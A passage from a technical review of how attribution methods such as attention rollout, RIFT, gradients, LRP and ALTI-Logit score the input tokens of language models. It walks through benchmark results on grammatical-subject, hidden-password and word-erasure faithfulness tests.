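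Standard rollout did not reproduce this profile. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a share of the text's length. The mismatch was 0.60 for standard rollout, because almost all of the score ended up near the first token. It fell to 0.09 when they replaced the equal split between residual stream and attention with a split measured in each layer. The effect of the equal split compounds across layers. If a position gives itself no attention, halving its weight in each of 28 layers leaves less than one part in 200 million at that position, compared with about 24% if attention contributed only 5% in each layer.

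Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the corrected rollout by scaling the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. The rollout correctly predicted whether the influence of the first and last tokens would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

So the fixed equal split causes much of the error in standard rollout's average profile. But a correct average doesn't show which tokens mattered in a particular prompt. For five of the ten models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed word content from the attention weights entirely, so their rollout gives the same scores for any text of a given length and can't distinguish "keys" from another word in the same position.

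Adding up paths can also mislead within a single prompt, because attention heads transform the vectors they read, and vectors that arrive by different paths can cancel out. Rollout's weights are never negative, so its paths can't cancel, and many weak paths can add up to a high score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact evolution of the model's hidden states.

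### Replacing 12 words in each prompt

Earlier evidence about rollout within individual prompts was limited. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 passages in which an irrelevant story excerpt comes before a scientific text that answers a question. They scored ten attribution methods by how much each credited the evidence rather than the story. Rollout came last on all four models, but a bias towards early tokens could alone explain this, since the story came first. The scores are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the score as a difference between two shares of a total of one, which can't exceed 1, but it reports scores of up to 5.10 for the best method. Two AI systems had marked the evidence, so the test measured agreement with their labels, not any token's effect on the output.

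Jin and colleagues measured such effects in four models: Qwen3-1.7B (base and instruction-tuned), Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Most of their prompts were artificial lookups that listed records such as "river: M" along with filler prose, and the model had to give the letter for one key. Some lookups required two steps, from a key to a word and from that word to a letter. In others, each key appeared twice with a value, and the model had to give the first of the key's two values. The remaining prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a one-word answer found in the paragraph.

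In each prompt, they picked 12 tokens and replaced them one at a time with another token of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter. This avoids the strange inputs that deletion can produce. For the lookups, they measured the change in the logit difference between the correct letter and a letter that was not among the values. For the Wikipedia questions, they measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. They tested each token with two different replacements and averaged the sizes of the two changes.

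They had expected effective resistance, which lets current spread over all paths, to work best. They turned to RIFT after effective resistance did badly on a first set of prompts and the single best path did well. They then fixed their code, sample sizes and success criterion before measuring any effects on 576 new prompts, divided into nine sets of 64. To succeed, RIFT had to beat rollout, attention flow and simple closeness to the end of the prompt on every set, and it won all 27 comparisons.

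The table gives the average correlation with the measured effects for each task. The second column of numbers shows how well the two replacements agreed with each other.

| Task | Prompts | Agreement of replacements | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
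| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Across the nine sets, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and none of the three methods compared with it exceeded 0.37. Attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. RIFT scored all the tokens of a prompt in a few milliseconds, while replacing every token of a Wikipedia prompt took 4.4 seconds on Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds on Llama.

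Methods that rely on position were at a disadvantage on most of these prompts, because the relevant record could be almost anywhere and position had little to do with the measured effects. In the two-step lookups, however, the relevant records came just before the question, and closeness to the end worked fairly well.

### How high a score could go

A token's measured effect depends partly on which word replaces it. Across the nine sets, the effects measured with the two replacements had an agreement of only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77% to 96% of that agreement. Its correlation with the average of the two was higher, at 0.52 to 0.68, but comparing this figure with the agreement between replacements would overstate how close RIFT is to the best possible result, because the average is less noisy than either replacement alone.

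Agreement between repeated interventions still understates the true ceiling. A score that gave each token's exact average effect over all possible replacements would predict the effect of a single replacement better than another replacement does, because only one side of the comparison would be noisy. By the standard formula, when two measurements correlate at *r*, a perfect score correlates with one of them at $\sqrt{r}$ and with their average at $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$. Here that gives 0.77 to 0.84 for a single replacement and 0.86 to 0.91 for the average. Jin and colleagues report the second range and caution that the formula is only a rough guide for rank correlations. By this estimate, RIFT achieved about 60% to 75% of the possible correlation.

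### What RIFT picks up

Much of RIFT's success on the artificial tasks comes from separating the relevant records from everything else. Jin and colleagues compared it with an indicator that marks only whether a token belongs to those records. The indicator correlated with the measured effects at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for RIFT. Using the indicator requires knowing where the answer is, but its result shows that a score could do well on this test without ranking the tokens within either group. Among tokens outside the relevant records, RIFT's correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. The effects there were small, and even the effects measured with two different replacements correlated with each other at only 0.29 to 0.43.

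The Wikipedia results are stronger evidence. RIFT correlated with the effects at 0.68 and 0.67 on the two models, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for an indicator that marked the answer word and the words from the question in the same sentence. Among the unmarked words, RIFT's correlations were 0.44 and 0.42, about the same as the agreement between two replacements. But Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly with a word copied from the paragraph, and Llama had answered just 43% of the questions they tried.

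Copying may suit RIFT particularly well. In 94% to 100% of the prompts in each set, the best path from the answer token stayed at the token's own position for some layers, then jumped once to the last position and stayed there. A simpler score would skip the path search and take the largest attention weight from the last position to the token in any layer. RIFT beat this score by 0.03 to 0.20, and the difference was statistically clear in eight of the nine sets. Yet the simpler score would have beaten rollout in all nine, with about 0.57 and 0.60 on the Wikipedia questions against 0.28 and 0.37. RIFT's advantage over rollout on those questions therefore comes mostly from not adding up paths, and less from searching for the best one.

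The electrical analogy also seems unnecessary. Scoring each token by the path with the widest bottleneck did as well as RIFT in four of the nine sets and slightly worse in the others. Jin and colleagues added these comparisons after the main test, so the criterion fixed in advance did not cover them.

RIFT's scores are always positive, so they can't show whether a token raised or lowered the probability of the answer. When Jin and colleagues used the direction of each effect as well as its size, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.47. This was still higher than the correlations for rollout, attention flow and closeness to the end, none of which exceeded 0.20.

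No prompt had more than 307 tokens, every answer was one token long, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. Longer answers may depend on information that the model collects in several steps, and only 34 prompts required two or more steps. Jin and colleagues left out the position-normalised versions of rollout and attention flow, although Abnar and Zuidema had recommended normalising in 2020. They also didn't test rollout with a measured split between attention and the residual stream, which might have done much better than the standard version. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply.

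## Gradient and relevance scores, tested where the answer is known

The methods in the last section use only attention weights, so they ignore what a model does with the vectors it attends to. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and ALTI-Logit instead start from the output and work back to the tokens. Researchers have tested these scores on prompts where they believed they knew which words should matter, either because grammar makes a verb's subject the relevant word or because they had hidden the answer in the prompt themselves.

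### Four ways to divide up an output

Let *f* be the output to explain, usually a logit difference, and $x_t$ the vector of input token *t*. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} f$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in that vector, which give the rate at which *f* changes as the number changes. The overall size of these slopes is the simplest score, and it is never negative. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by its number and adds up the results:

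$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f(x) \cdot x_t$$

In a transformer, these scores describe only how *f* responds to tiny changes in the input, and they need not add up to *f*. They would be exact and would add up to *f* if *f* were a weighted sum of the input numbers.

Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as vectors of zeros, to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

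The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a teaching page on attribution, warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically. The points along the line are also mixtures of vectors, and these mixtures may not correspond to any word.

LRP starts with the whole of *f* at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Where a layer computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, each input receives a share of the score $R_j$ in proportion to what it contributed:

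$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, compares this to dividing someone's after-tax income between two jobs in proportion to the gross pay from each. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to the model's constant terms.

LRP needs extra rules for transformers because some of their steps are not weighted sums. The usual version treats attention weights as constants, so a token gets credit for the information that attention heads take from it but not for its effect on the weights. AttnLRP splits the credit equally between an attention weight and the vector it multiplies, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the vectors that determined the weight. The softmax step does not preserve the total credit. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which applies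 AttnLRP to language models' mistakes, accepts this on the grounds that the method is more faithful than the alternatives.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that LRP and AttnLRP are each equivalent to gradient times input on a modified model. The modifications leave the model's output unchanged but hold certain quantities fixed when computing the gradient, so the methods differ in which ones they hold fixed.

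Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, took another approach with ALTI-Logit. Since the final vector is a sum of everything the layers added, they could calculate how much each layer added to the logit by reading each position. But the vector at a position already mixes several tokens, so they multiplied each of these amounts by a token's estimated share of that vector:

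$$R_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_j \Delta^{\ell}_j\, m^{\ell-1}_{j,s}$$

Here $\Delta^{\ell}_j$ is the amount that layer $\ell$ added by reading position *j*, and $m^{\ell-1}_{j,s}$ is token *s*'s share of the vector at position *j* as it entered the layer. In the paper's example, one position adds 10 to a logit and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 6. The shares come from multiplying matrices across layers, as in attention rollout, but they depend on the vectors as well as the attention weights.

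| Method | What the token scores add up to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Nothing in general | The model is nearly linear around this input |
| Integrated gradients | *f* at the input minus *f* at the baseline | The baseline is a sensible comparison |
| LRP | *f*, apart from constant terms | Attention weights and the scaling in normalisation are constants |
| AttnLRP | *f* only approximately | Weight and vector deserve equal credit |
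| ALTI-Logit | *f* minus what the feedforward blocks at the last position add directly | Tokens mix in fixed proportions |

### The scores for "keys" and "cabinet"

We can apply these methods to "The keys to the cabinet" using a much simpler invented model that matches the first two rows of the earlier table. In this model, "keys" adds 4 to an internal signal, "key" would add −3, and "cabinet" adds −1. The logit difference between "are" and "is" equals the signal, up to a maximum of 2.5. The original prompt produces a signal of 3 and a logit difference of 2.5. With "key" in place of "keys", both are −4.0.

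Gradient times input gives both words a score of zero because the signal is already above the limit, so a tiny change to either vector has no effect. Integrated gradients was designed to avoid this problem, which is called saturation. With a baseline of zeros, the signal reaches the limit five-sixths of the way from the baseline to the input, so "keys" scores 4 × 5/6 = 3.33 and "cabinet" scores −0.83. LRP passes the full 2.5 back and divides it in proportion to 4 and −1, which gives the same two scores. In a deeper network the two methods would usually differ.

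Neither score for "keys" equals the effect of changing it to "key", which is 6.5. Integrated gradients would give exactly 6.5 if the baseline were the prompt with "key". The other vectors are the same in both prompts, so the method would assign the whole difference to "keys" and zero to "cabinet". The baseline therefore determines what the scores explain. With a baseline of zeros, they measure what the words add to an input that no text could produce.

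### Scores compared with the grammatical subject

Arras and colleagues tested LRP, AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit and two gradient scores on about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences from a collection that originated with Linzen and colleagues. They used an automatic parser to find each verb's subject and counted that word as the evidence. They excluded sentences in which the parser found no ordinary subject or did not recognise the verb as present tense. They also left out integrated gradients, because its settings need tuning and users can't tune them without knowing the right answer.

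BERT, which fills in missing words, received the whole sentence with the verb hidden. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 received only the words before the verb, typically eight or nine tokens. Each method scored the tokens to explain the logit difference between the singular and plural verb, and only correct predictions counted. The table shows the percentage of prompts in which part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

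| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient size | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
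| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

No method was best on every model. ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama. On the smaller BERT model, the size of the gradient did as well as AttnLRP. Treating attention weights as constants helped on GPT-2, where LRP beat AttnLRP, but hurt on Llama and BERT. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differed, so a good result on one model family is weak grounds for trusting a method on another.

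Gradient times input was close to chance on GPT-2 and not far above it on Llama. Better gradient methods may exist. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) report that two new gradient-based scores beat established ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, but they tested the scores by removing tokens, not by comparing them with annotations.

Finding the subject is also a lenient criterion. When Arras and colleagues measured how much of the total positive score fell on the subject, it was at most 41% with any method and model. The rest went to other tokens. On Llama, for instance, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the marker that opens every text.

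The benchmark has no baseline for position. Arras and colleagues describe every sentence as having at least one attractor between subject and verb, but in the five examples they show, the subject comes right before the verb. If that order is common, a method that simply favoured recent tokens would do well.

Mistakes in the annotation can matter as much as the choice of method. Ferrando and colleagues had run a similar test but, according to Arras and colleagues, counted the first subject in the sentence as the evidence, even if it belonged to another verb. The measure was the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so a subject ranked first scores 1 and one ranked second scores 0.5. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on small GPT-2 in the original test and 0.81 with the corrected subjects.

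### An earlier study of a recurrent model

Hao had already compared LRP scores with grammatical subjects in 2020, to test whether an LSTM language model relied on the subject. Hao assumed that LRP was right, whereas Arras and colleagues assumed that the models relied on the subject and judged the methods by whether they identified it.

Hao used ten sentence templates and counted how often the subject had the largest score, whether positive or negative. The subject had the largest score in 65% of simple sentences such as "The senators laugh", but in only 32% of sentences such as "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs", where the model still chose the right verb 84% of the time. Across the templates, this percentage and the model's accuracy correlated at 0.65. Hao concluded that identifying the subject was crucial to the model's success, but a correlation over ten templates is weak evidence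 for that.

"The" also often received about as much relevance as the noun after it, which is odd because "the" is the same in the singular and the plural. The scores alone can't show whether LRP was wrong about this or the LSTM used "The" to adjust how strongly it counted the noun, which was Hao's interpretation.

### A password hidden in a long prompt

Another test, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used an invented fact as the known answer. The researchers inserted a sentence giving the password to "the zone of Hagazin" into a long, irrelevant essay and asked the model for the password at the end. The model could not have learned the password in training, so it had to take it from that sentence. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated the hit ratio, which is the share of the total attribution score that fell on the opening instructions,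 the password sentence and the question.

The table gives hit ratios for Mistral 7B, averaged over different positions of the password.

| Method | How it scores a token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | Size of the slopes | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | Slopes times the token's vector | 13.6% | 1.8% |
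| TDD | Projects internal vectors onto the vocabulary | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | Average effect of adding the token to random subsets of the prompt | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | Effect of changing the attention to the token | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | Attention weights, with the importance of each head learned from ablations | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimisation | Learned change in attention to the token | 45.3% | 15.4% |

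At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods in the table put more than 94% of their score on the essay. The results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were similar. On Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than assigning equal scores. Zhang and colleagues did not test LRP, AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit or integrated gradients, so we can't tell from these results whether those methods fail too.

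The hit ratio exaggerates how much the methods deteriorate with length. The relevant parts of the Mistral prompts were about 72 tokens long, whether the prompt had 1,000 tokens or 10,000. Based on the published ratios, the average relevant token's AT2 score was about three times that of the average irrelevant token in the shorter prompts and about eight times in the longer ones. AT2's hit ratio fell because the longer prompts had over ten times as many irrelevant tokens, each with a small score. The method might still work well for someone who wants only the few highest-scoring words. Gradient times input gave relevant tokens only about two and a half times the score of irrelevant ones even in the longer prompts, which is a poor result on either measure.

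Zhang and colleagues developed their alternative, attention bias optimisation, from an experiment with three contradictory passwords in one prompt. The model preferred the first. They added increasingly large numbers to the raw attention scores of the second password's sentence, before the softmax turned these scores into weights. The probability of the second password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

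To score the tokens of an ordinary prompt, they give each token *i* one adjustable number $\alpha_i$, which they add to its raw attention score in every head and layer. They then search for the values that minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where *y* is the token the model produced and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards extra attention that makes *y* more probable, and the second charges for it, so only useful tokens should keep a high value. The learned values are the scores. The search takes 50 to 200 steps for each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary from run to run.

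This method still put about 85% of its score on the essay at 10,000 tokens. It did best in a separate test, where Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring 95% of tokens from long question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B then answered 51% of the questions correctly when the deletions were based on this method's scores, 36% when they were based on AT2, and 10% when they were based on gradient times input.

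However, a learned bias measures how the model would respond to more attention on a word, which may differ from how much the model originally relied on that word. Zhang and colleagues took 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong because it overlooked or misread a word such as "remaining". When they picked out the word by hand and raised the attention to it, the model solved 45 of the problems. Boosting a word can therefore have a large effect because the model had neglected it.

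### The right verb for another reason

The main objection to these tests is that they use grammar to decide which word should matter, and the model may have relied on a different one. An early Pythia model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will often get the verb form right. When that noun isn't the subject, a faithful method would be marked wrong for crediting it, while a method that always credited the subject would get a perfect score. A match with the annotation may therefore show only that the explanation is plausible, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

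Hao found a likely case in sentences such as "The farmers smile and swim". The LSTM chose the right form of the second verb 99% of the time, but the subject had the largest score in only 25% of cases. The first verb and the conjunction scored highly instead. Two verbs joined by "and" normally share a subject, so the model could have copied the plural from "smile" without using "farmers". If only "farmers" is annotated as correct, giving "smile" the largest score would count as a failure of the method.

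*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes the general argument but accepts that human annotations have some value. Gradient methods don't use the annotations, so if their scores match the human evidence, the match may well come from the model. But it can also come from the method's own bias, such as rollout's bias towards early tokens.

The objection is weaker against the password test, because an invented password has no other source. Zhang and colleagues do assume that the essay has no influence, but the essay could draw attention away from the password and so lower its probability. The objection applies fully to the AI-marked evidence that Pramanik and colleagues used, even though they kept only the words that both AI systems marked.

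The most direct check is to change the annotated word and see whether the prediction changes with it. It did in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, which used sentences made from templates. This gives some independent support to the GPT-2 columns of the benchmark. Arras and colleagues did not report such a check for their own sentences, and it would be especially useful for Llama.

Researchers can also remove prompts that offer a second clue to the verb's number. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences like "Many people have", because "many" signals the plural as clearly as "people" does. The filters that Arras and colleagues describe would not catch these prompts, or prompts where an earlier verb with the same subject gives the number away.

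Another test is to compare the scores when the model is right with those when it is wrong. If a model relies on the subject to choose the verb, the subject's score should be lower when the model gets the verb wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found that the annotated words' contributions differed between right and wrong predictions in GPT-2 XL. That is hard to explain if ALTI-Logit favours subjects regardless of what the model does.

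Replacing the model's trained weights with random ones should also expose this kind of bias. If the subject still gets the highest score, that score reflects the method or the layout of the sentence. Bau Lab recounts a 2018 study of image models in which plain gradients and integrated gradients passed this check, while two other popular methods produced similar pictures for trained and random models. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a score can change with the weights and still be wrong.

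When scores and annotation disagree, the scores can be used to predict a new mistake by the model. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) describes models that classified molecules very accurately, although the attributions often missed the atoms the true rule used. The researchers used the wrongly credited atoms to design molecules that would fool the models. A similar test for the LSTM would change "smile" to "smiles" and leave "farmers" unchanged. The resulting sentence is ungrammatical, but if the model then preferred "swims", the scores would have been right and the annotation wrong.

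## Erasing words from the input, and how the replacement changes the result

Most automatic tests of faithfulness can be run without knowing which words should matter. The researcher erases the words that an attribution ranks highest and records how far the probability of the model's answer falls. But the researcher must choose what replaces each erased word, even if it is only a gap, and this choice can change which attributions look faithful.

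### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard measures for a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability a model gives its chosen answer on text *x*, and let *r* be the words that an explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

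Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the chosen words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, so a low value is good. Suppose that a model gives "A superb, moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive (all the probabilities here are invented):

| Chosen words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
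|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| superb | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| superb, moving | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

"Superb" is almost enough for the prediction by itself, but deleting it changes little because "moving" can take its place.

To test methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, average comprehensiveness was 0.44 for LIME, 0.18 for gradients, 0.11 for attention and 0.08 for random scores. On a fact-checking dataset, sufficiency was 0.122 for both attention and random scores.

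LIME has an advantage in tests that delete words because it also deletes many random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, gives a general result about infidelity, the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how changes to the input affect the output. For any fixed distribution of changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to their effects. A method that learns from deletions therefore tends to do well in a deletion test, whether or not deletion is a good way to test faithfulness.

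### When the text becomes odd

The main objection to deleting words is that it produces inputs unlike the text the model was trained on, so a drop in probability may show only that the model reacts unpredictably to fragments.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often such inputs arise. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned its words lower probabilities overall than those of 99% of the original sentences. The table shows their results for an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on short film reviews. Each range covers three attribution methods, and each figure is an average over changes to between 10% and 50% of the tokens.

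| What happened to the highlighted words | Out-of-distribution texts |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% |
| Hidden from the attention heads | 63–81% |
| Replaced with a mask marker | 93–99% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" marker | 97–100% |
| Rewritten by one of two Pythia models | 1–3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-J | 6–11% |

On a version of Gemma fine-tuned to classify the reviews, no kind of change put more than 2.3% of the altered inputs over the threshold. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to altered inputs. It could also mean that the measure no longer works, because fine-tuning may have made the model's probabilities a poor guide to which texts are unusual. With the mask marker, between 0.0% and 0.5% of the altered inputs exceeded the threshold, fewer than the roughly 1% of original sentences that exceed it by definition.

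### Having another model rewrite the words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh proposed replacing the words an attribution highlights with fluent text that points to a different answer. They trained three language models as editors by masking 5% to 50% of a text's tokens and having each model reproduce the original from the masked text and its label. In the test, they masked the 10% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest and had the editor fill them in, given the classifier's second most likely label. If the rewritten text did not change the classifier's answer, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. By this measure, the most faithful attribution is the one that needs the least masking to change the answer.

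For the fine-tuned Gemma on short film reviews, attributions based on gradient size required masking 32% to 36% of the tokens, compared with 44% to 46% for random scores. Integrated gradients did about as badly as random scores, though it used only five steps between the baseline and the input. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, the best methods required about 41%, and no method consistently beat random scores on sorting news by topic. The limit on masking makes these differences hard to interpret. Since masking rose in steps of 10 points, an average of 45% means that at least about half of the texts had reached the limit.

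The three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly for both versions of Gemma. For the instruction-tuned version, however, the rankings based on deletion, markers and hidden words agreed poorly with one another. The editors' consistency counts in favour of rewriting, but all three had learned the same task, so they could share a bias.

Rewriting adds evidence as well as removing it. An editor that must make "A superb, moving film" negative could turn "superb" into "dull", but it could also replace "A" with "Hardly a". "A" would then look important, although the original prediction did not depend on it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit quirks of the classifier. Jin and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their test of RIFT by replacing each token with another of the same kind. This is easier with the letters in a lookup task than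 with adjectives in a review.

### Training the model to expect gaps

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, changed the model instead of the replacement. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on 16 classification datasets. They left half of the texts in each training batch complete and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half.

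The new models did not lose accuracy on complete texts. When Madsen and colleagues masked every token, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the new models did as well as that baseline. In a statistical test on the internal vectors, masked texts were consistently in-distribution only for the new models, apart from some fully masked texts.

They then masked the tokens that each attribution method ranked highest, 10% at a time, and compared the accuracy loss with the loss from masking random tokens. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, so random masking scores zero. On short film reviews, a version of leave-one-out that masks tokens instead of deleting them scored 51.6. Integrated gradients scored 31.8, gradient size 12.2 and gradient times input −3.7.

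Much of that gap comes from the signs of the scores. Unlike gradient size, leave-one-out and integrated gradients distinguish words that support the answer from words that oppose it, and removing only the supporting words can push the model to the opposite answer. Without the signs, leave-one-out fell to 16.6 and integrated gradients to 13.7.

Masked fine-tuning makes erasure a fairer test, but only for a model trained this way. Anyone relying on the results must therefore deploy the fine-tuned model, and can't use them to judge an existing model without that training. Madsen and colleagues also note that the method does not directly apply to text-generating models, although they suggest ways to adapt it.

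### Keeping the same share of words

Even with a suitable replacement, a comparison is unfair if one attribution method removes more words than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a test meant to disrupt the input less than deletion does. The test keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to the token's score, which is between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the vector to zero. Attributions with higher average scores therefore keep more words.

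On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 on the test's version of sufficiency, where higher is better, and the gradient methods got 0.086 to 0.089. Taken at face value, this would mean random scores were the more faithful explanation.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a text's scores to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that

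$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token *i*, *n* is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the share of words that every method must keep on average. Scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01 would keep 35% of the words. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 50% and leave the ranking unchanged. The test then repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 5% to 95%.

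After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, however, they still beat three of seven established methods on one model and two on the other. For short film reviews, attributions did better than random scores only when $\pi$ was above about half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed more context than smaller values of $\pi$ left them, or whether the attributions had ranked the top words badly. The original objection also still partly applies after their correction, because a zeroed vector does not correspond to any word.

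### Deletion and replacement in seven models

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares two ways of erasing words, which it calls operators, on the same attributions. Both keep the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranks highest. Deletion removes the other tokens, while retrieval infill replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, filtered to remove words that indicate the answer.

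They measured how much of the prediction survives as

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score when only the chosen words remain, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score on an empty input. In their example, the full text "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72, and an empty input scores 0.50. The two words therefore preserve 0.22 of 0.28, or 79%.

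Basu and Chakraborty then drew 50 random sets with the same number of tokens for each text and calculated the win rate, the share of these sets that the attribution beat. They criticise ERASER for having no random baseline, but DeYoung and colleagues did report average results for random scores. The randomisation test is new, and it shows how unusual an attribution's result is compared with random token sets from the same text.

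They used 500 examples from each of four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). The attributions were gradients and attention weights, with the attention weights averaged over all heads and layers. The table gives the win rates for attention in percent, first with deletion and then with infill.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
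|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
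| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

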